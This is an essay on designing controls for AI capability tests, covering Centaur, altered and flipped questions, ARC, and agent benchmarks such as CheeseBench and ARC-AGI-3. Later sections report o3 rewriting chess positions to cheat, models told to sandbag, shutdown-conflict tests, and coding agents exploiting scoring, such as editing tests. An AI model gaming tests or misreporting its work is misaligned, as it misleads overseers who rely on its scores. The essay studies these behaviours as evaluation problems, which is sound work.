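New questions can detect memorization, but they miss reliance on the cue because the same writers repeat the habits that produce it. Removing the question detects reliance on the cue, though not memorization. Changing a question so that its correct answer flips separates all three shortcuts from the capacity. It creates a conflict item, where recalling the old answer or following the cue leads to the wrong answer. Such items are also the hardest to write well.

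### Removing the part that should be needed

The first check became well known in 2018 through a task called natural language inference. A program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The task should require the premise, but in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone. It was right on about 67% of one large collection and 53% of another, while guessing would be right about a third of the time. People had written each hypothesis to fit a requested answer, and they often used a negative word such as "nobody" to write a contradiction. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak and colleagues (2018) did much the same with ten collections, and on a number of them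 they beat the strategy of always giving the most common answer.

These results show that a program can score well without the premise, but not that every program with a high score ignored it.

### Centaur

Two groups applied the same check in 2025 to Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Binz and colleagues built Centaur by further training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on written transcripts of experiments. According to Pirolli's *Not Even Wrong* (2025), the transcripts covered more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. In one experiment, people learned which kinds of tree to plant in two gardens. The transcript begins with the instructions, then describes each tree, the key the person pressed and the points that followed. Centaur has to predict each key press from everything that came before it.

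Centaur predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments, according to *Centaur: A model without a theory*. Those existing models are mostly small and mathematical, and psychologists built each one for a single kind of task. Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Pirolli notes that in their 2024 preprint they claimed it was the first true unified model of human cognition, but softened that claim for publication in *Nature*.

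The measure of success is the negative log-likelihood. If the model gave probability p to the key that the person then pressed, its loss on that trial is −ln p, and the tester averages this over trials. Lower is better, and a coin toss between two keys scores 0.693. A predictor can get well below that without knowing anything about the task. If people repeat their previous key 80% of the time, a predictor that knows only this scores

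−(0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2) = 0.500

A predictor that understands the task but ignores the habit scores 0.611 if its 70% confidence in the likelier key is justified, which is worse than the habit's score.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns in people's sequences of choices. When they removed the task information and kept the history of choices, Centaur still beat the specialised cognitive models. In some other tasks they removed the history but kept the task information, and Centaur did worse than those models. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), which reconstructs the conditions, explains that in the second case Centaur had to predict each trial in isolation, given the full task description.

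One possible objection is that Centaur could have worked out the missing task from what remained of the text. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, therefore went further, with three altered inputs for each of the four tasks that Centaur predicted best:

| Condition | What Centaur received | Compared with the cognitive models |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction free | The record of trials, without the instructions | Better on 4 of 4 tasks |
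| Misleading instruction | The record of trials, under an order always to output J | Better on 4 of 4 tasks |
| Context free | Only the keys people had pressed | Better on 2 of 4 tasks |

If Centaur had obeyed the misleading instruction, it would have put nearly all its probability on J. With only 1% left for another key, its loss whenever a person pressed that key would have been 4.6, far worse than a coin toss. Instead it went on predicting the keys that people had actually pressed. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. (Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes the order as "Please choose option A" and says that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers. In the paper the letter is J, and the score measures how well Centaur predicted people, who were often wrong.)

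The context-free result is the most informative of the three. A list of keys contains no trees, gardens or points, so a predictor that beats a cognitive model with such a list is using the sequence alone. But Liu and Ding were too strict in expecting a model that understood the task to fall to about chance without the context. People's key presses are not random, so a predictor that fully understood the original task could still beat chance by noticing that someone tends to press the same key twice.

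The misleading instruction is harder to interpret. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* points out that it contradicts the task without removing any information. Centaur was also trained to predict what a person in a transcript does next. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that all of Centaur's experiments are therefore the same task, completing a story about somebody else. In Liu and Ding's transcripts, the instruction says always to choose J, but the person repeatedly presses other keys. A sensible reader would soon stop expecting J. Centaur's prediction for the first key in each transcript would be a fairer test, because the person hasn't yet disobeyed at that point.

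Liu and Ding also found that Centaur did significantly better with the original input than with any altered version on all four tasks, so it was using something in the text they removed. They suggest that the original transcripts may simply have looked more like its training data. That is possible, but one would also expect this result if Centaur made some use of the task.

The design of the comparison with cognitive models also favours Centaur. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists normally fit a cognitive model to one person's earlier choices and test it on that person's later ones. In the Centaur comparison, the cognitive models have to predict the choices of people they were never fitted to.

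Namazova and colleagues then let Centaur make the choices itself. In one task it picked between two slot machines for 100 trials. The first machine paid out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and after trial 50 the odds swapped. Suppose a person picks the first machine 55 times and then the second 45 times. A rule that repeats the last choice predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but if it had to play the task itself, it would never switch machines. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices in this task better than the original Llama did, but when the models made their own choices, Llama behaved more like the learner. Centaur adapted only weakly to the swap. In some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end, and in others it seemed to choose at random.

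In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people have to discover an unstated sorting rule that changes without warning. A specialised model did better than Centaur at both predicting people and behaving like them on this test, which Centaur's further training had not included. In a third task, which its training had included, Centaur predicted people about as well as the specialised model but did not show the main effect the task is designed to measure, which is that people explore more when more choices remain.

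Live Science asked the Centaur team about Liu and Ding's findings but had received no response by the time it published. The team's strongest counter-evidence, which the article also reports, is that Centaur predicted the choices of participants whose data it had not seen, as well as people's choices in unfamiliar scenarios. The result for new participants is weak evidence, because new participants in an old experiment repeat their choices in the same ways as the old ones did. The result for unfamiliar scenarios is better evidence, and Liu and Ding tested only four tasks. The critics' results make it likely that a good part of Centaur's lead comes from habits in people's choices, but they don't show that Centaur makes no use of the task.

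### Changing details that should not matter

The second check keeps the question the same but changes something a person would ignore. In one of Mitchell's examples, the letters abc change to abd, and the solver has to change pqrs in the same way. OpenAI's GPT-3 had equalled or beaten people on several sets of analogy problems, including this kind. Mitchell and Martha Lewis rewrote the letter problems with a made-up alphabet, either shuffling some letters or replacing letters with symbols such as % and &. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and later GPT models did much worse.

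Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, took a series of such steps with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They tested transitive inference, which means concluding that A is bigger than C after being told that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. In the main version, the prompt listed six pairs that placed seven items in order, and the model then had to compare any two of the seven. The items were animals ordered from largest to smallest, animals in the reverse of their real size order, or random eight-character strings. Half of the versions used the sign ">" instead of "bigger than".

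| Version of the task | GPT-4o correct |
|---|---|
| Short questions such as A against C | 100% |
| Animals in their real order | 97% |
| Random strings | 92% |
| Animals in reverse order | 78% |
| Pairs of words learned by trial and error | 40% |

The animals in reverse order are conflict items, because the prompt and the real world give opposite answers. By the formula used earlier for the long-hand rule, GPT-4o seems to have gone by real animal sizes on about 19% of the comparisons (97% − 78%). On the rest, it would have followed the prompt with an accuracy of 0.78/0.81, or 96%. A model that reasons well from what it is told but sometimes falls back on general knowledge would produce these numbers. The effect is real, but a person reading quickly that a mouse is bigger than a horse might make the same mistake.

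The last row comes from a task that experimenters use with pigeons and monkeys. Rane and colleagues arranged seven unrelated words in a hidden order. They showed GPT-4o only neighbouring pairs, ten times each, and told it whether each choice was correct. The word earlier in the order was always correct, so the second word was correct when paired with the third but incorrect when paired with the first. GPT-4o learned the pairs within three to five trials. The researchers then tested it on new pairs from the middle of the order, because a word at either end had always been right or always wrong and could be placed without any inference. GPT-4o scored 40%, which the researchers treat as chance.

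They conclude that GPT-4o has no general ability to make transitive inferences. The first four rows fit that conclusion badly, since 92% on random strings is hard to reach without some such ability. The word task doesn't state a relation such as "bigger", so a solver has to assume that the pairs fit into a single order, which they wouldn't in rock-paper-scissors. Animals often pass this test, but some theories explain their success by a gradual build-up of reward value for each item, which requires no inference. The low score shows that GPT-4o didn't treat the feedback as evidence of an order, but not whether it could reason from one. The model is also now two years old.

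Altering a test can introduce a new cue. Rane and colleagues describe how Brannon and Terrace tested whether monkeys can judge the number of shapes in a picture. If all the shapes are the same size, larger sets cover more of the picture, so a monkey could respond to area instead of number. The experimenters held the total area constant, but this made the shapes in larger sets smaller, so a monkey could respond to their size. They eventually used seven sets of pictures, each addressing a different way to pass without judging number.

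### Flipping the right answer

Some false-belief tests for children use stories like this one. A girl reads the label "chocolate" on a bag full of popcorn, but she has not looked inside. Asked what she thinks is in the bag, several language models correctly answered chocolate. The psychologist Tomer Ullman then changed the story to make the bag transparent, so that the girl could see the popcorn. According to Voudouris, in a blog post for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, the models still answered chocolate. Extra blank space in the text, which should make no difference, could also change their answers.

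The table predicts this pattern for a subject that recognises a familiar question and gives the familiar answer. The pattern could also arise if the models understood transparency less well than belief, because a solver has to notice that the girl can see into a transparent bag. These were early models, and the transparent bag has since been discussed widely enough to be in the training text of later ones, so a new model that gets it right may just have seen it. Flipped items, like any others, become less useful as tests once they are in the training text.

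Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used games instead of stories. The best move in these games depends on what the opponent expects. In rock-paper-scissors, each player played 40 rounds against each of three computer opponents, which differed in how many steps ahead they reasoned about the player. A fixed habit that beat one opponent would therefore not beat the others. For the models, the researchers replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z, because models have a bias in the ordinary game. OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) adjusted to the more sophisticated opponents and did better than people.

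In their other game, the player is an employee who decides on each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while a computer plays the employer and decides whether to inspect. Some models also played a version in which they first had to predict the employer's move. These are the average payoffs per round:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prediction first | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
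| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | At chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | – | – |

People did about as well as GPT-5 and as GPT-4.1 when it predicted first. Sohail and colleagues say that the prompt worked by improving the models' reasoning about the opponent's actions, but their figures make this doubtful for two of the three models. Gemini's payoff rose by more than half although its predictions were worse than chance, and DeepSeek's rose by about 40% with predictions no better than chance. Across the groups, those that changed their move more often earned more. The employer in this game adapts to the player, so a player that stops repeating itself may do better simply because it is harder to exploit. Similarly, the rats earned more sugar water when a longer walk made their choices less predictable.

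The study compares rival explanations in a way that the story tests cannot. The researchers fitted several mathematical models to each player's choices, including one that learns only from its own payoffs and does not represent the opponent. They also checked whether the best-fitting model could reproduce the player's behaviour when it ran by itself, a check that Centaur failed. They report signs that the language models reasoned about the opponent, to very different degrees. The 2,099 AI players were repeated runs of only four models, so they provide little evidence about language models in general.

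### Writing new questions

Questions written after the training cutoff cannot be in the training text. Questions that the tester has kept secret are almost as unlikely to be there, at least until somebody runs them on a company's computers. François Chollet wrote 1,000 puzzles for a test called ARC, published 800 and kept the rest secret. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Mitchell reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a new set of 100 puzzles that Chollet had designed for testing commercial models, a score it is unlikely to have reached by remembering those particular puzzles.

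Shortcuts can still work on unseen puzzles. Mitchell's group gave o3 and two other models a simpler set of puzzles in the same format, each built around a basic idea such as horizontal and vertical, and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. When the models produced the correct grid, they gave the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The models received each grid as an array of numbers standing for colours, such as 8 for light blue, and some of their rules were about the numbers. On one puzzle, Google's Gemini used the numerical properties of the colour codes, which a person looking at colours could not do. On the same puzzle, o3 gave a rule that didn't fit the examples but happened to produce the right grid.

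How much weight this deserves depends on whether the model used the rule it stated. As evidence that it did, Mitchell reports that the rule nearly always matched the grid the model produced, even when the grid was wrong. This rules out careless descriptions, but a model could also produce a grid in some other way and then describe a rule that fits it. Mitchell calls such statements only a first approximation to the mechanism.

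### Missing controls

Besides tests of robustness and mechanism, Mitchell wants researchers to watch for their own tendency to see human traits in machines, design controls for rival explanations, distinguish what a system can do from how it performs on a given test, and study its errors. She thinks controls are perhaps the most important of these and says that AI researchers mostly neglect them.

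Her example from psychology is a 2007 study in which infants watched a wooden shape struggle up a hill. One puppet helped it up and another pushed it down, and the infants usually reached for the helper. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top. They varied which puppet's episode included the bounce, and the infants preferred that puppet. When both episodes included a bounce, the infants chose each puppet half the time. The original study's first author replied that the second group had made the climber's goal less clear. In 2024 researchers in 37 laboratories repeated the original study with many more infants and found no significant preference for the helper.

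In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute make a similar complaint about research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that people did not intend. They compare the field with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes, where researchers relied on striking anecdotes and unwittingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. Inferring a sinister ability from a test needs the same support as inferring an impressive one.

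In one example from Summerfield and colleagues, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, found that they did, and warned that models might hide their abilities. A model that merely follows instructions would also give wrong answers. In another example, researchers reported that models cheat at chess. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study's definition of cheating also included unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, and a model that simply plays badly would make unexpected moves too.

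Summerfield and colleagues also suggest a control for studies in which a model has conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down. The tester could keep a similar conflict but change the scenario, so that the model has to recommend one dessert after learning that another is better. If the model wavers just as much over desserts, its wavering over the shutdown isn't particular evidence of self-preservation. They don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely, and they say some of the studies are well designed.

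### When an altered question is unfair

A model may do worse on altered questions for reasons other than having relied on a shortcut. The shuffled alphabet tests analogy, but it also makes the solver keep track of an unfamiliar order of letters. Mitchell's comparison with people helps rule out this extra difficulty as the cause, because people coped with the change, but a task that is easy for people can be hard for a language model, as the arithmetic with large numbers showed.

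Mitchell gives several cases in which a score understated what a model could do. When her group showed models the coloured grids as images, the models did badly, but they sometimes stated the intended rule and then got the size of the grid wrong. Hu and Frank found in 2024 that some small language models assigned higher probabilities to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, but did poorly when asked which sentences were grammatical. Another study found that GPT-4 made more errors when the correct answer was unusual text, even if the task was otherwise equivalent. This is a problem for the second and third checks, since an altered question often has a less usual answer than the original.

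The tester can measure the extra burden separately. Suppose a model solves 90% of the ordinary letter puzzles and 60% of those with a shuffled alphabet. The tester adds a control question that involves no analogy and asks only which letter comes next in the shuffled alphabet, and the model gets 70% of these right. If finding the letter and making the analogy succeed independently, and each puzzle needs both once, then

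accuracy at the analogy = 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 0.86

Most of the drop would then come from handling the alphabet. If the model had got 98% of the control questions right, the same calculation would give 0.61, and the tester would have good reason to think the model's success with the ordinary alphabet depended on familiar letter sequences.

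## Testing AI agents that receive feedback

An AI agent is a model that acts in steps and sees the result of each step. A coding agent, for example, edits a program, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits again. This feedback plays a similar role to the girl's raisins, and ordinary benchmarks, which present each question once, don't provide it. The agent may therefore succeed because of what it found out during the test, as Harlow's monkeys did.

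Suppose each problem has four options, and the tester says "right" or "wrong" after every attempt. One solver knows nothing and guesses, but never repeats an option that has failed. The other has the target capacity, is right 80% of the time at first, and then guesses among the options that are left:

| Solver | First attempt | Within two attempts | Within three | Within four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
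| Guesses and eliminates | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Has the capacity | 80% | 87% | 93% | 100% |

Whether the later columns are misleading depends on the claim. Someone who wants a coding agent to repair faults where it can rerun the tests freely should count repairs that took several tries, because trying again is part of the job. Only the first attempt should count as evidence for the claim that the agent understood the fault from reading the code. Other tests measure learning from feedback. The tester then learns little from the first attempt and needs to know how fast the score rises and what happens when the right answer changes.

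Language models are easier to test than animals in one respect. The model itself usually stays the same throughout a test, and earlier attempts affect it only through the text that the surrounding software passes back to it. The tester can remove that influence by deleting the text, which isn't possible with what a chimpanzee has learned over weeks of following the Knower.

### Two planets

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, tested whether models can give up an answer that has stopped working. The model plays a space explorer who picks planet E or planet V on each of 250 trials and wins or loses 100 gold coins. In one hidden state, E wins 80% of the time and V 20%. In a second, these odds are reversed, and in a third, both planets win half the time. The state changes once the player has chosen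 the better planet on at least 7 of its last 10 choices, or after 16 trials at the latest. (In the even state, the planet that used to be worse counts as the better one.)

On the fixed schedule, the states always cycled in the same order: E better, even, V better. On the random schedule, the next state was equally likely to be either of the other two. Before each choice, the model saw a list of all its earlier choices and their outcomes. The instructions warned that the better planet might change several times. They allowed only a single letter as an answer, so the model could not write out any reasoning.

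DeepSeek-V3.2, Google's Gemini-3 (the Flash version) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 each played 200 games on each schedule. All three stayed with a planet after more than 93% of wins, but they seldom left one after a loss:

| Player | Schedule | Shifted after a loss | Trials on the old planet after a change | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 118 |
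| Gemini-3 | Fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 126 |
| Gemini-3 | Random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 131 |
| People | Separate task | 49.5% | 2.9 | 137 |

A good player would not shift after every loss, because even choosing the better planet loses one time in five. But a player that shifts after only 4% of losses will hardly respond to a change.

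A player that guesses at random wins 125 of 250 trials on average, because the two planets' chances of winning always add up to 1. On the fixed schedule, GPT-5.2 won slightly fewer trials than that and DeepSeek-V3.2 far fewer. Except on the first trial after a change, a player that strictly follows win-stay, lose-shift picks the better planet on 80% of trials in the uneven states, so it wins 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. Including those first trials and the even state, it would win about 147 of 250 trials on either schedule, more than any of the three models.

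Wang and colleagues conclude that a high total reward can hide rigid choice. Their best example is Gemini-3, which on the random schedule won almost as often as people did but took much longer to leave the old planet. However, guessing earns nearly as much, so calling these totals high is an overstatement.

They also report that the random schedule made the models more persistent while increasing their wins. Part of this may come from how they measured persistence. They counted how long a player kept choosing the planet that was better in the last uneven state. On the fixed schedule, the next uneven state always favours the other planet. On the random schedule, it favours the same planet again a quarter of the time, and a player that rightly stays put then adds to the count. (No state lasts more than 16 trials, so the longest averages in the table must include trials from after the next change.)

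To find out why the models held on, Wang and colleagues fitted a learning model to their choices. Each planet has a value Q, which starts at 0 and changes after the player chooses that planet and gets outcome r, where r is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss:

new Q = Q + η(r − Q)

The learning rate η can differ between wins and losses. A second number, β, determines how strongly the player favours the planet with the higher value:

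P(choose E) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(Q_E − Q_V)))

Suppose the current planet has a value of 0.5, the other has 0, and the player loses. With the estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 on the fixed schedule (η = 0.026 for losses, β = 3.3), the value drops to 0.46 and the probability of staying goes from 84% to 82%. With the estimates for Gemini-3 (η = 0.26, β = 7.4), the value drops to 0.11 and the probability of staying goes from 98% to 69%. DeepSeek-V3.2 barely learned from losses, whereas Gemini-3 learned from them but still tended to choose the planet with the higher value, even when the difference was small. This diagnosis depends partly on the equations. When Wang and colleagues used a version that also adjusts the value of the planet the player didn't choose, Gemini-3 too seemed to learn less from losses (0.14) than from wins (0.37).

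### Sorting cards

Other models have done much better when a rule changes, at least with more guidance and room to reason. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, adapted three tests designed for people into the NeuroCognition benchmark. One is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Centaur had trouble with. The player matches a card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, and learns only whether the match was correct. After five consecutive correct matches, the rule changes without notice. A player scores 5/g for a rule it completes in g guesses, and zero for a rule it never completes. The easy version averages these scores over six rules.

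Even a very good player will usually score less than 1, because it has to make a mistake to discover that the rule has changed. Suppose a player keeps a rule until it fails, then tries the others without going back, and each option card matches the given card in only one way. After a change, it makes one error and then has an even chance of picking the right rule next, so it needs 6 or 7 guesses and scores 0.77 on average. It averages 0.85 on the first rule and 0.79 over six rules.

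Eleven people averaged 0.782 over all versions of the test when they had to remember their earlier moves, and 0.838 when they could see a record of them. The second figure is the fairer comparison, because the models always had the record. These are some scores on the easy version:

| Player | Cards described in words | Cards shown as pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People, without a record | 0.815 | 0.786 |
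| People, with a record | 0.859 | 0.855 |
| GPT-5 | 0.848 | 0.824 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.804 | 0.861 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.841 | 0.107 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.230 | 0.420 |

Each model had only three runs per version, so small differences mean little and large ones are more informative. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, handled rule changes well when it read descriptions of the cards, so its low score with pictures probably reflects trouble seeing the cards rather than inflexibility. Qwen3-VL-235B did badly even with written descriptions. When feedback had already ruled out at least one rule, it chose by a ruled-out rule 73% of the time, while GPT-5 never did.

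The instructions name the three properties and tell the player to stick with one for as long as it is correct, which is the win-stay half of the rule. A high score therefore shows that a model can keep track of feedback and follow this advice, but not whether it would have worked out the strategy on its own.

### Simple agents for comparison

A tester can calculate the expected score from guessing when there are two planets, but not when an agent wanders around a room. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual laboratory where an agent looks for food in an arena with walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks. The researchers find the chance level by running an agent that picks one of nine actions at random, repeats it for about five steps and picks again.

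They also use an agent with hand-written rules, which heads for any food it detects and turns when it gets stuck. In a test where fruit fell from a tree, this agent did about as well as Dreamer-v3, a learning program with 200 million adjustable parameters that had practised the task for a million steps. An agent can therefore score well on that test without learning. In another test, where the agent had to press a button to release food, the hand-written rules did not do significantly better than random actions, because the agent could find the button but not tell which side to press. Passing the button test is therefore better evidence of learning than passing the fruit test.

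The environment's main battery has 900 tests based on animal experiments, and an earlier competition ranked 64 programs on it. The few hand-written rules about walking towards food would have placed 27th, ahead of more than half of the entrants, and the random agent would have placed 60th.

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) used similar comparisons for language models on nine tasks from rodent research, including mazes, a lever box and a test of memory over a short delay. The model receives a text-character map, moves around it and gets rewards. It isn't told the goal of any task, but its general instructions advise it to repeat what brought a reward and change what did not.

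| Agent | Average success over nine tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% |
| Rodents (approximate) | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.0% |
| Random actions | 38.0% |
| Simple learner | 31.2% |

The average over the nine tasks doesn't show how differently agents did on individual tasks. The simple learner keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought in each situation. Its average is below that of random actions because it failed every maze, but it got 98% in the lever box and 100% in the shuttle box, where an animal must change compartments on a signal to avoid a shock. Most of the leading language models got only 10 to 40% in the shuttle box.

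In the Morris water maze, a rodent has to learn where a platform is hidden underwater. The text version shows the platform as a symbol on the map, and another comparison agent, a program that takes the shortest path to the symbol, succeeded every time. A language model could do the same without learning anything about the maze.

The comparison with rodents is weak. Bugaud estimated the animals' figures from published learning curves, which used different measures, and treats them as rough reference points. The models' scores on each task come from whichever of three ways of drawing the map worked best. The leading models had only 10 trials per task with each kind of map, so luck alone would raise these scores. A model whose true success rate was 80% with all three kinds would average about 90%. Bugaud reports that using one kind of map throughout lowers scores by roughly 5 to 15 points, enough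 to put Claude Opus 4.7 level with the rodents or below them. The averages also pool early and late trials, so they can't show whether a model learned a maze by exploring it or recognised a famous experiment from its training text.

### Keeping the battery hidden

Developers can also prepare an agent for a particular test. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019), which describes the first version of the environment, points out that psychologists usually want to know what an animal does the first time it meets a type of maze, so practice on similar mazes would spoil the test. But AI researchers commonly train an agent on thousands of mazes and then test it on new ones of the same type.

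To show the difference, Beyret and colleagues trained one agent on small square mazes and another in arenas with walls placed at random. They then tested both on four types of maze:

| Training | Small square maze | Larger square maze | Scrambled maze | Circular maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square mazes | 99% | 78% | 55% | 41% |
| Random walls | 64% | 70% | 53% | 39% |

On small square mazes, the first agent looks far better at finding its way, but most of that advantage disappears on the circular maze. The 99% therefore measures mastery of one type of maze more than general navigation skill.

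For this reason, the organisers of the first competition kept the tests secret until it ended. Entrants could train their agents in any arena except the 300 test layouts. Once a battery is public, a score is hard to interpret unless the developers disclose what they trained on, and Beyret and colleagues ask everyone who uses the released tests to disclose this. Training on the tests does not guarantee a high score, however. Voudouris and colleagues later trained a standard learning program on one version of each of the 300 tasks, and it would have placed 61st in the competition, one place below the agent that acts at random.

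### What belongs to the model

An agent's score also depends on the harness, the software that connects it to the task. The harness controls what the model sees, how much of the past it gets back and how many actions it may take at once. In CheeseBench, such changes moved the score of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, between 20% and 57%. The model did better when the harness returned only the last step than when it returned the last ten, although the exact figures are uncertain because there were only 15 trials per task. Bugaud concludes that the benchmark measures a model together with its interface.

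ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 as a successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, measures a solver's ability to learn during the test. The solver enters an unfamiliar interactive environment without instructions and has to find out by acting what the goal is and how to reach it. The foundation keeps the environments it uses for verified scores private so that developers can't train on them directly, though they can still train on similar ones.

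People can solve all of the environments. The best model at the release scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. On 3 September the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gave two scores for OpenAI's new model:

| Harness | GPT-6 Astra | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every company's model | 62.7% | The model with a common set of tools |
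| Provider Adapter, with context-management features designed by OpenAI | 99.9% | The model with its maker's system for handling earlier steps |

Both scores come from the same day, so the 37-point difference does not reflect progress over time. The foundation uses the lower score, 62.7%, to compare models, so that is the figure to cite for a claim that GPT-6 Astra is better than Claude Opus 5 at learning in new environments. The higher score shows that a system built around GPT-6 Astra can master almost all of these environments.

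The 99.9% score depended on a very capable model as well as the harness, so The Next Web's (2026) headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. The 62.7% score is not the model's "real" ability either. A common harness may lack something the model needs, just as the moving container kept dogs from showing what they knew about objects out of sight. A tester could learn more by giving several companies' models equally good context management. If they all improved by a similar amount, the common harness had probably been lowering their scores. If only GPT-6 Astra improved, it may make unusually good use of context management, or the features may suit that model in particular.

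### When the agent finds a flaw in the scoring

An agent that can try things and see the results may find a way to pass without doing the task. For example, a coding agent might change the tests instead of fixing the program. Because the agent finds this kind of shortcut during the test, the tester may not have known to list it beforehand.

METR, which evaluates AI agents, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows that the estimate can depend on whether runs that exploited the scoring count as successes. METR does not regard its figures for that model as robust.

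Some invented numbers show how this happens:

| Length of task | Solved as intended | Exploited the scoring | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| 2 hours | 65% | 10% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| 8 hours | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 15% | 65% |

For the same behaviour, the agent's time horizon is 4 hours if exploits count as failures, 8 hours if they count as successes, and a little under 6 hours if the tester leaves out runs with exploits.

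Each way of scoring exploits involves an assumption. Counting them as successes credits the agent with work it didn't do. Counting them as failures treats it as unable to do that work, though it may have taken the easier way, like the bumblebees that stopped choosing by size. Leaving them out assumes that the agent would have done as well on those runs as on the others, which is doubtful if it looks for flaws mainly when it is stuck. The tester should report all three figures, then repair the scoring and rerun the affected tasks with a fresh copy of the agent. The tester should also report the exploits themselves, because an agent that games a test may do the same in real use.

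### A working procedure

Before the test, the tester should decide whether to measure what the agent can already do or how well it learns. To measure what it can already do, the tester should start every problem in a new session, with the agent's notes and files deleted and the environment reset. To measure how well it learns, the tester can let the agent keep its memory and have another copy attempt the same problems without it. The difference between their scores shows how much the memory helped.

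The record should list first attempts, made before the agent has had any feedback on the problem, in separate columns from later attempts. It should also give the number of tries allowed. If the agent can run a checking program at any time, each check that returns a result counts as feedback, even before the agent submits an answer.

The tester should then run simple agents on the same tasks, with the same limits on steps and attempts. One should act at random and another follow a win-stay, lose-shift rule. A third can use the hand-written rule that seems most likely to work, such as walking towards visible food. If any of them does nearly as well as the model on a task, the model's success on that task is little evidence of anything more sophisticated. The tester should report all scores by task, since an average can hide both a trivial task and one that the model fails.

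Finally, the report should state what feedback the agent received, how often it came, how much of it the harness kept, and whether the instructions explained how to use it. For the four-option problems at the start of this section, a few lines are enough: "The agent attempted thirty new problems, each in a fresh session. It received 'right' or 'wrong' after every attempt and could see its earlier attempts. It solved 80% at the first attempt and 93% within three. An agent that guessed at random, without repeating wrong answers, would solve 25% at the first attempt and 75% within three."
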